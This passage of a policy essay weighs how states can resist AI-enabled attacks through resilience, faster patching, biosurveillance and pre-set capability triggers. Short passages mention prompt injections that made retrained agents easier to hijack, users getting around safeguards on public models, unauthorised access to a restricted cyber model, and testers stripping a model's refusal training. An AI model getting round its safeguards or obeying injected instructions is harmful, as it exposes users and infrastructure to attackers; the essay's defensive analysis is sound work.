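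Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the promises not to attack and the close watch on foreign AI described earlier, it calls for enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Its main aim is to make both the AI industry and society more resilient. Companies would hide, disperse and harden their facilities, and the country would train its population, protect essential services and practise running them in a degraded state. Mazarr argues that a strategy of threatened sabotage reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a first strike without retaliation, so a standing threat to launch one would have weakened that peace.

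The promises are the weaker part of this plan. A broken promise not to fire missiles would be obvious, but covert sabotage might not be. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models promises to limit AI development and finds that checking on a rival deters less cheating as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish the cheating. A promise not to commit sabotage would have the same problem. Hardening and backups would work even if the promise failed.

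Reassurance still matters, because a strong defence will not stop a government that thinks waiting is worse than attacking. Wohlstetter pointed out that Russia had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, and that its leaders might risk a nuclear war if they feared an American attack or the loss of their satellite states. Mueller cites Japan, which chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation. He notes that most resilience measures add little to a country's power to attack, so they should frighten a rival less than new weapons would.

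### What would strike back?

A nuclear second strike meant bombing a city, but the AI equivalent depends on which kind of attack the country has just absorbed. A rival that is losing the AI race might attack laboratories to slow them down, and backup data centres are a sensible defence against that. A rival that has made a software-driven jump in capability is more likely to use its new system against armed forces, power companies or banks, and backup data centres would do little to protect them. The Rideout strategy covers both cases, but Mueller's chapter is almost entirely about the first.

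The defender's own AI could serve as the second strike by attacking the rival's networks in return. The six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force had to clear are a useful test of this idea.

| Hurdle | For a bomber or missile | For AI used in retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime | Stay affordable, without accidents or false alarms | Pay for spare systems every year without making theft easier |
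| Survive the attack | Escape the warheads aimed at the base | Keep a working model, chips, electricity and staff |
| Decide and pass on the order | Reach a submarine after headquarters is gone | Work out who attacked, with networks down |
| Reach the enemy | Carry enough fuel | Find a way into the rival's networks |
| Get through active defences | Evade fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Get past defences run by the rival's better AI |
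| Do damage despite shelters | Destroy protected targets | Break something that the rival cannot quickly repair |

The fifth hurdle is the hardest after a software-driven jump. Wohlstetter observed that one old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many supersonic jets and missiles. An AI system a generation behind may be unable to do comparable damage, because the rival's better system may already have found and repaired the flaws the older one can exploit.

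For countries that have them, nuclear weapons are therefore still the more dependable second strike. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would need an extremely complicated operation to work the first time, with no realistic way to test it. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from outside networks and keep several means of delivery. It could also threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacker tried to use its lead to invade.

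The submarines in this argument may become easier to find. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed. The factor of ten is an assumption, not a forecast, but the scenario exposes a weakness in the earlier calculation about ten submarines. The enemy's chance of sinking all ten was tiny because each submarine's chance of being sunk was independent of the others'. A new sensor that made the sea more transparent would reveal all of them together.

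Nuclear retaliation also deters only very large attacks. Mueller is certain there is a level below which a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where it is. For example, a government would not destroy a city because an attack had wiped out its tax records. Mazarr wants the ability to retaliate with many different tools, which would help with medium-sized attacks if the government could identify the attacker. Countries without nuclear weapons have to rely on the non-nuclear tools, on allies and on their ability to keep functioning.

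### Could an AI industry survive a first blow?

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest part to save. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company could keep offline copies in several vaults for far less than the model cost to train. But each copy gives spies another opportunity to steal the weights, and a backup doesn't help if a saboteur corrupted the model before the company copied it.

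Data centres are much harder to protect. Like Wohlstetter's bomber squadrons, they put a lot of money in one place, and they depend on power stations and transmission lines that an attacker may find easier to hit. Spreading the work over more sites makes a missile attack more difficult but gives less protection against hackers. A Soviet planner needed at least one warhead for every separate base, whereas a hacker could get into ten data centres through one flaw in software they share. For dispersal to work against hackers, some sites would have to use different software or stay off the network, and either would slow ordinary work.

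People can't be backed up, and Mueller includes researchers and even investors among the possible targets of assassination or coercion. A company can have several people learn each important system and keep some of them away from the main site, but its best researchers usually want to work together. The United States has some protection because its AI industry is large and spread across competing companies, but those companies may resist paying for protection that makes them less efficient. Mueller recommends serious exercises in which experts play the attacker, because the worst weaknesses may not be the obvious ones.

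Wohlstetter complained about "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", plans that assumed the enemy would attack in the way that best suited the defence. A modern equivalent would be building missile shelters for data centres while leaving an administrator's password easy to steal.

### If the rival keeps getting stronger

The nuclear analogy is weakest after the first strike. An attacker that fires a missile has one fewer missile, and a surviving submarine is as dangerous as it was before the attack. An attacker with better AI may use the same program again on other targets, and the AI can keep improving. Time, which Frelinger considers an asset, might then work against the defender.

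Suppose a rival's system is twice as capable as the defender's, on some measure. If both double every six months, the rival is still twice as capable after a year. If the rival's AI speeds up its own development and doubles every three months instead, the rival is eight times as capable after a year. Surviving the first blow is worth much less in the second case, because each month of recovery leaves the defender further behind. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) draws the same distinction for economies, between a temporary early lead and one that reinforces itself.

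Mazarr and Fearon give reasons to expect something closer to the first case. On Mazarr's gradual path, superintelligence would arrive in some fields long before others, so no country would gain an advantage in everything at once. A new drug or material still needs testing and a factory. Fearon likewise notes that turning a military idea into a working force takes physics, engineering and training. Mueller assumes that armies and economies will take more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. He also suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work through espionage and put it to better use.

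Followers can catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did in reasoning, though a secret military project might reveal much less to them than OpenAI's public announcement did. Mazarr also assumes a gradual path, which leaves out much of the surprise that a software-driven jump would bring. These replies are more convincing for factories and armies than for a program that breaks into computers.

A plan to survive an attack can shorten a war even if the rival doubts the plan, but it deters only a rival that believes in it. During the Cold War, Moscow could count American submarines in port and knew it could not find most of them at sea. Software defenses are harder to demonstrate. A government that publishes exactly how its networks would withstand an attack helps the attacker, and a rival with a new AI system may believe it has found flaws the defender does not know about. Wohlstetter warned that a defender's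 uncertainty about the enemy's weapons does nothing to deter the enemy, who knows them better. A government can, however, demonstrate its ability to recover. If it shuts down the main control system of a regional power grid and runs the grid by hand for a week, foreign observers can see that an attack would achieve less than they had hoped, without learning how to carry one out.

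## The case for defences that are always running

A government needs standing defences to keep a hospital's computers working, because nuclear retaliation would not do so. These defences can help even when warning time (W) is zero, but the government has to pay for them every year, including the years when nothing happens.

Defenders can design a standing defence around the things any attacker has to do, even though they don't know which rival model will come. A hacker who wants to stop a water company's pumps must get into its network, gain an administrator's rights, reach the machines that control the pumps and send them a harmful command. Better AI might make every step faster, but the hacker still has to take them. Similarly, a pandemic virus has to infect people, whoever designed it, and infected people shed genetic material that a laboratory can detect.

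Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos take a similar approach to analysis. They study how AI changes the conditions in which people create threats, rather than examining one AI-enabled threat at a time. They do this because it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out how someone would build a particular one. They also worry that a list of separate fixes would make leaders feel safer than they are. This is advice about what to study, not a design for defences, but they do want the government to continuously run an "AI Factory for Defense Science". Large numbers of AI agents on a government supercomputer would look for new ways to defeat American defences, because the country cannot otherwise know what a rival's agents might find.

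### Finding the flaws first

A search of this kind is already under way in cybersecurity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's May progress report on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an early total of more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

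Attackers can use the same skills. Anthropic reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

Richard Danzig, US Navy secretary under President Clinton, argued for moving quickly in a 2025 RAND paper subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview about the paper, he argues that whoever uses a new capability first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. He says this is true whether AI favours attackers or defenders in the long run, which he does not predict. A defender who uses it first can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, and an attacker who uses it first can plant something in the system that stays after the repair. Being first matters even when everybody can use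 the same model, because some organisations will adopt it months before others.

Danzig expects the US military to be among the slow ones. Its services fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and each promotes its own specialists, but cyber has no service of its own. Officers often spend two or three years at Cyber Command and then return to their main careers. He thinks waiting for AGI has become an excuse for neglecting what existing models can do.

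Repairing a flaw helps only if the rival would have found it too. There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, have several times seen a researcher independently find a security bug that an AI tool had already found. After a software-driven jump, though, the rival's model might also find flaws that the domestic one missed. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, the domestic model finds 80 of them, and the owner repairs 60. A rival whose model finds 95 still has at least 35 to use. That is fewer than before the repairs, but an attacker may need only two or three.

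### Letting defenders in early

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for programmes like Glasswing, in which the developer of a model with advanced cyber skills decides who can use those skills, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Just Security reports that OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They are in more than 15 countries and include power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, so the programme reaches only a tiny fraction of them.

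An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US government a larger role. According to the Federation of American Scientists, security agencies use a classified test to identify the models with the most advanced cyber skills. Participating developers then let the government use those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under two further provisions, described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is to help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators gain access to the models, and a shared clearinghouse is to coordinate efforts to find flaws and distribute fixes.

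The 30-day period is voluntary, and R&D World's *Why Washington Wants a 30-Day Look at Frontier AI Before It Ships* gives the earlier figure as 90 days. In the 2025 interview, Danzig asked for a broader partnership in which companies and government would exchange staff and national security would have a leading place in release decisions. He said if the government could not secure this by agreement, it would eventually do so by regulation, which he did not favour.

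Ten days after the order, the government issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's newest models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* reports that this was apparently because unauthorised people had reached restricted models and users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. It also warns that the restrictions might waste a brief opportunity to strengthen American networks. Glasswing was still reporting results in November, but the episode exposed a weakness in any defence that depends on a rented model. A power company that uses such a model to check its software every night can't run those checks if it loses access, and a foreign ally has even less say over whether access continues.

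Defenders also need more than access. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, observes that many defenders lack the money, expertise, incentives or trust to use AI, especially in critical infrastructure. The first organisations to adopt it are therefore likely to be those that already have good security teams. A small water company with one part-time technician may need somebody else to do the work.

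### The head start and the repair queue

The value of early access depends on how long foreign developers take to catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by training on those models' answers. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic traced about 16 million such exchanges to three Chinese companies using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

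In that time, somebody must confirm that a reported flaw is real, the developers must write a repair (a patch), and every owner of the software must install it. Anthropic reported in May that patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. That average presumably covers only finished repairs. Maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and some developers fix flaws without announcing it, but Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

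The queue has grown since then. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public figures in November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported his results. Of 5,276 distinct, confirmed flaws in the public register, developers had publicly fixed 217, or about 4 percent. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings, and the register showed only 15 new fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because some are unannounced. Some of the reports in the queue may also matter little. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, checked 34 of the 45 reports he received. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity.

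Companies patch flaws faster when they own the code. Customers used a publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had issued over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 in that month's release, compared with a monthly average of about 100 in 2025. The main shortage is of people who can check reports and repair shared software, rather than of advanced AI.

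Once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed, so owners have to install it quickly. Google has found at least one hacking operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks without a human, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Owners were often too slow even before this was automated. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting in secret. The WannaCry worm used the same flaw 59 days later, infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide, and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

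Administrators have good reasons to hesitate to install updates immediately. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April 2026 Microsoft security update that could make some of the servers that control company networks restart repeatedly. A hospital that tests each update for two weeks avoids that kind of accident but leaves a known flaw open in the meantime.

Automatic updates can cut the delay to hours. In October 2026 a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys behind certain digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Chrome began blocking the certificates within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in under three. Hackaday expected software other than browsers to take a very long time to do the same.

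A hypothetical example shows how these delays interact with a rival's progress. A domestic model finds a flaw on day 0, and writing the patch takes 14 days once somebody starts. Half of the computers that still need the patch get it every 60 days with manual installation, or every 5 days with automatic updates. In the two slower versions of the example, nobody works on the report of the flaw for the first 120 days. The table gives the share of computers still vulnerable when the rival's model becomes good enough to find the flaw.

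| How defenders handle the flaw | Rival ready on day 60 | Rival ready on day 180 | Rival ready on day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate work, manual installation | 59% | 15% | 2% |
| Immediate work, automatic updates | Under 1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 120-day wait, manual installation | 100% | 59% | 7% |
| 120-day wait, automatic updates | 100% | Under 1% | Almost none |

A head start of six to twelve months is enough if developers start promptly and owners install what they receive, but it leaves little margin if the report waits in a queue. A software-driven jump may give the rival an equal model on day 60 instead of the expected day 365, and automatic updates won't help if developers haven't written the patch by then. If the rival overtakes the domestic model, there is no head start.

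An office with limited staff could sensibly save time by first repairing the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, as Hackaday recommends. By mid-November, the list included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026. But it records what attackers have already done, so it is less useful for predicting what a rival with a new capability will exploit. The rival's AI may be able to use flaws that earlier attackers found too difficult.

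Old equipment is even harder to keep secure, because some connected devices run for 20 years, often long after anyone last thought about their software. Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027, but owners still have to install them. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the expert consultation described in the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, says that security will keep getting less attention than new products unless incentives change. A regulator could make infrastructure companies replace unsupported equipment or disconnect it from the internet. That would take years in some industries, so other protections have to allow for machines that nobody will ever patch.

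### After an intruder gets in

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can go. A company divides its network into parts with few connections between them and checks all traffic that crosses. A clerk who opens an infected email then exposes the office computers but not the pumps. If an attacker has to pass four barriers and has a 70 percent chance at each, the chance of passing all four is about 24 percent. If better AI raised the chance at each barrier to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 66 percent. As with the ten submarines, this calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, and four firewalls of the same make may share a flaw.

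Manual fallback protects against a wider range of attacks, because no program can hack a lever that isn't connected to a computer. In December 2015 hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of regional power companies. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A company can't do this if it has removed its manual switches or no longer employs anyone who knows how to use them.

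Recovery depends on having a clean copy of what the attacker destroyed. When the NotPetya malware wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, an essential record of its network survived on a machine in its Ghana office that a power cut had taken offline. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. A backup deliberately kept offline gives the same protection, and regular practice shows whether staff can restore it.

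In July 2026, the think tank CSIS tested some of these choices with members of the US Congress in an exercise described in *Red Kraken*. The politicians defended American transport during a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

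The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport sites, it added attacks on logistics software and IT suppliers. It later turned to the data that planners used to schedule cargo. The Americans had advance warning throughout, since the scenario began with intelligence that China was preparing cyberattacks on transport, but they did not know where the agent would strike next. This was partly a result of the rules, which let the agent see the defence before choosing where to attack. Real attackers often have the same advantage. CSIS recommends backups that nobody can alter, stronger logins and manual procedures for military suppliers, as well as better early warning of how rivals use AI.

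These measures can also make decisions easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about AI systems that escape human control, but one of its arguments also applies to attacks by a rival state. Leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the country can survive it, so Gruetzemacher prioritises food supplies, medicine and backup power. A minister who knows that hospitals can work offline for three days can disconnect their network on the first doubtful report and reconnect it if the report was wrong.

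### Defences against a new disease

RAND ran ten Viral Uplift exercises on how AI might contribute to biological threats and published the findings in April 2026. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous people. But they ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. The exercises collected expert opinion and did not test whether surveillance works.

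A laboratory that sequences all the genetic material in samples from sewage or hospital patients can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, whereas a test for influenza finds only influenza. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means finding it when one-sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. This is tactical warning, because it comes after the release, but it does not require anyone to have known about the rival's AI.

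Screening DNA orders works at an earlier stage. Many researchers buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI could weaken the comparison by designing a harmful protein whose sequence resembles nothing on the list. Screening is also more useful against small groups than against a rival government, because a state that owns synthesis machines does not need to place an order.

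The most versatile stockpiles are protective equipment. A well-fitted respirator filters an airborne virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory, while a stored vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones. Specific vaccines are still worth having. Danzig told ChinaTalk that when he wanted some troops vaccinated against anthrax in the 1990s, members of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg supported Danzig, telling them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

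A country facing a new disease has to make a new vaccine quickly. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December, 332 days later. Designing the first vaccines took only days, so most of the delay came from trials, approval and production. A government can prepare for those stages by paying for spare factory capacity and agreeing trial plans in advance. It still needs respirators to protect people in the months before the doses arrive.

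Generous and colleagues mention a distributed system of rapid countermeasures as one possible answer, though they are unsure how well it would work. They also point to a long-standing reluctance to spend money on threats that may never appear. Biological defences are easier to justify because sewage monitoring and vaccine factories are also useful in natural outbreaks, which will happen whatever a rival's AI can do.

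### New attacks and stolen tools

A defence that learns from known attacks may fail against an unfamiliar one, and the training can make the defence weaker. In an experiment reported by Help Net Security, researchers at three universities retrained AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests. A company that relies on AI to recognise intruders should therefore assume the AI will miss some.

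Fast patching also can't stop attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a patch existed. Segmentation or a detailed log of the intruder's movements might have limited the damage. Manual controls and offline backups don't depend on recognising the attack, so they are the most reliable cyber defences against a capability nobody has seen.

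The other worry is that attackers will get hold of defensive tools. At least one group has gained access to Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers, according to Just Security. *Asymmetry by Design* accepts that restrictions can't fully keep such abilities from adversaries, who may steal a model, use an open one that is slightly behind, or develop their own. Updates can also carry attacks. In November 2026 somebody put a password-stealing program into two releases of an official Microsoft package for building AI agents. An owner who installs every update immediately will sometimes install something like that, so developers have to protect the update system as carefully as the software it repairs.

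Restricting access still gives defenders some time, and Lawfare calls the gap between a capability's first demonstration and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". But it also means that useful models reach everyone else later. For now, AI helps more with finding flaws than with repairing them. A register of thousands of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing, because a rival could use it without an advanced model. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were mostly short of time, but their request also makes sense as security policy. A programme that finds flaws much faster than anyone can fix them should spend any extra money on repairs.

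## The case for triggers that a state fixes in advance

Some protective measures cost too much to keep running all year. A water company can pay staff to work its pumps by hand for a week, but hardly any company would pay for the extra shifts permanently. Somebody has to decide when to start such a measure, and if ministers begin that debate only after a rival's breakthrough, they may decide too late. With a trigger, a state or company holds the debate earlier, under less pressure, and settles what it will do if an AI system shows a certain capability.

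### If-then commitments

The idea of fixing triggers in advance comes from the safety policies that AI companies wrote for their own models. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces the first version of the idea to early 2023 and to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and where Painter directs policy. Holden Karnofsky, who also helped develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

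Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Under the rule, the developer could release the model only in a form that would not give determined users that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. People who expect such a model next year can accept this rule, and so can people who think it will never exist, because if the sceptics are right, the rule requires little beyond testing. The rule is therefore attractive to a government that cannot forecast foreign AI development.

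In December 2024, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six capabilities that might justify such a commitment. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a novice, and raising a modest state programme to the level of top experts. Two concern hacking: raising a modest state programme to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of doing more than $100 billion. He thought the case for damage on that scale was weaker for hacking than for some of the other capabilities.

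Another of his criteria is that the protection must be hard to provide. If a cheap measure would remove the danger, a developer should take it now. Governments can divide their measures in the same way. Offline backups are cheap and useful against ordinary criminals, so they should be a standing defence. Staffing every pump by hand is worthwhile only when an attack looks likely.

The rest of the scheme needs more changes when the actor is a state and the model belongs to a rival. Karnofsky's protections are all steps a developer takes, such as training a model to refuse requests, guarding its weights or pausing work on its successor. Washington cannot order a laboratory in Hangzhou to take any of them, and the laboratory itself cannot recall weights it has already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls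 can still help after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. The "then" in a state's trigger must therefore be something the state can do itself, which mostly means protecting its own systems.

### What a workable trigger contains

A trigger should start from a capability that people would recognise as dangerous, such as shutting down a water supply without human help. Karnofsky complained that phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance" in company policies left too much room for interpretation. A bare test score is precise, but it may no longer mean much once models have trained on similar questions.

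Karnofsky suggests testing for the capability with what he calls limit evals, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. For hacking, specialists like those a modest state employs would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. An American nuclear laboratory once did something similar when it asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers would start with easier tasks, such as navigating a small office network, because a model that fails those is unlikely to manage something harder, such as taking over a power station.

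That kind of reassurance is becoming harder to get. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. If a model passes every available test, its score no longer shows how far it is from danger. Painter suggests that some triggers may have to depend on usage records or incident reports instead. For a state, an incident would also work as a trigger when no one had tested the model involved.

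The threshold should include a safety margin, so that action begins when the capability is near. A state can work out the size of the margin from its preparation time (L). Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the limit for foreign models doubles every four months, and the necessary repairs take eight months. Models will double their limit twice during the repairs, so the work has to start when they reach 10 hours:

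**threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L ÷ doubling time)**

This calculation can fail if software advances produce a sudden jump in capability. If one foreign model manages 8 hours and the next manages 50, the repairs start eight months too late. Models' cyber skills have already risen very quickly. Just Security reports that the security company Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late autumn. The margin is useful when progress is fast but continuous. After a jump, a trigger helps only if the action it triggers takes days, or if standing defences can hold until that action takes effect.

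Someone must have the authority to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and a deadline for doing so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the current American arrangement because the same agency sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, which leaves nobody to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, act as outside assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. Outside assessment would take some extra time, though waiting for other countries to agree would probably take more. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations were too slow during their simulated crisis, and they recommend arrangements that countries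 can activate quickly.

The action that a trigger sets off needs a budget, legal authority and written orders before the alarm. Participants in RAND's exercise about a robot insurgency named a detailed response plan, prepared before the crisis, as one of their three main priorities. A plan can also fail because its trigger measures the wrong thing. Before 2009, several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic. The WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus had spread rather than how severe it was, and the 2009 swine flu turned out to be fairly mild. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated roughly 6 million people. The trigger worked as designed, but it would have been better to order the first few million doses on evidence of spread and the rest on evidence of severity.

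Every part of the rule needs an expiry date, including a finding that a model is safe. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. By April 2026, newer AI agents had made cyberattacks available to many more people, including those without expertise. A government relying on the earlier result would have been wrong within about a year. Emergency measures also need an end date, because officials who impose a restriction rarely want to risk blame for lifting it too soon.

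### Most alarms may be false

The false alarms that make sabotage so risky are also a problem for triggers. Suppose a government tests 1,000 foreign models, 20 of which have the dangerous capability. If the test catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27 percent of the alarms are correct.

A safety margin raises the share of alarms that are false. If testers lower the pass mark so that they catch 98 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 15 percent of the others, only about 12 percent of the alarms are true. A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If another laboratory examines the original 67 models with a different test of the same accuracy, it should confirm about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and clear all but two or three of the harmless ones, so about 87 percent of the confirmed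 alarms would be true. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which might not hold if, for example, both laboratories used the same replica of a power station.

The two tests together would miss nearly four of the 20 dangerous models instead of two, and confirmation takes time. A government can deal with both problems by attaching a modest action to the first alarm and a severe one to the confirmed alarm. An action is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true, multiplied by the damage the action would prevent, is greater than the action's cost. Suppose a $10 million repair drive would prevent $200 million of damage from a dangerous model. If the first alarm has a 27 percent chance of being true, the expected benefit is $54 million, so the government should start repairs immediately. Disconnecting a whole industry's equipment for a month might cost $400 million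 and prevent $1 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $270 million after the first alarm and about $870 million after confirmation, so the government should wait for the second test.

The share of dangerous models will also change. If it rose from 2 to 10 percent, about two-thirds of the first test's alarms would be correct, even if the test itself had not improved. A rule that triggered too easily in 2026 might not trigger easily enough in 2028, which is another reason to review it on a fixed date.

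### A foreign model that can attack a water supply

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a new model, and a European government wants to know whether the model can attack infrastructure without human help. The government's testing institute has built 20 replicas of the networks that run the country's water companies. Testers undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, give it hacking tools and plenty of compute, and tell it to stop the pumps.

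| Level | What sets it off | Who declares it | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | With hints from testers, the model reaches the pump controls on at least one replica | The institute's director, within a day | Water companies receive a warning and records of the attack, check their offline backups and start urgent repairs | After 30 days, unless testers confirm the result |
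| Restriction | Without help, the model stops the pumps on at least four replicas, and a second laboratory gets a similar result on its own networks | The director and the national cyber agency, within seven days of the alert | Companies close remote access to the pumps and put staff on the manual controls; public bodies stop using the model | After 60 days, unless ministers renew it |
| Emergency | Investigators find an AI-run attack of this kind on a real water company | The cyber agency, immediately | Companies under attack run their pumps by hand; ministers meet to decide on any response abroad | When each company has rebuilt its network from clean copies |

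The alert uses a lower standard because its actions are cheap and most would be worth doing anyway. Restrictions are disruptive, so they depend on two laboratories. The restrictions would go ahead unless ministers cancelled them, and ministers would have to give a parliamentary committee their reasons in writing.

Suppose that companies need 10 days to put the restrictions in place, and that an alert on day 0 is confirmed on day 7. With a trigger fixed in advance, the restrictions would take effect on day 17. If ministers instead debated for 20 days after the confirmation, they would not take effect until day 37. The trigger would therefore put the restrictions in place before a first attack on day 30, but not before one on day 10.

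Public bodies can stop using a model only if they know where they are using it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times in November 2026, says officials have discussed requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim is to discourage reliance on these models, but the disclosures would also make a later restriction faster to carry out. The rule would be easy to repeal.

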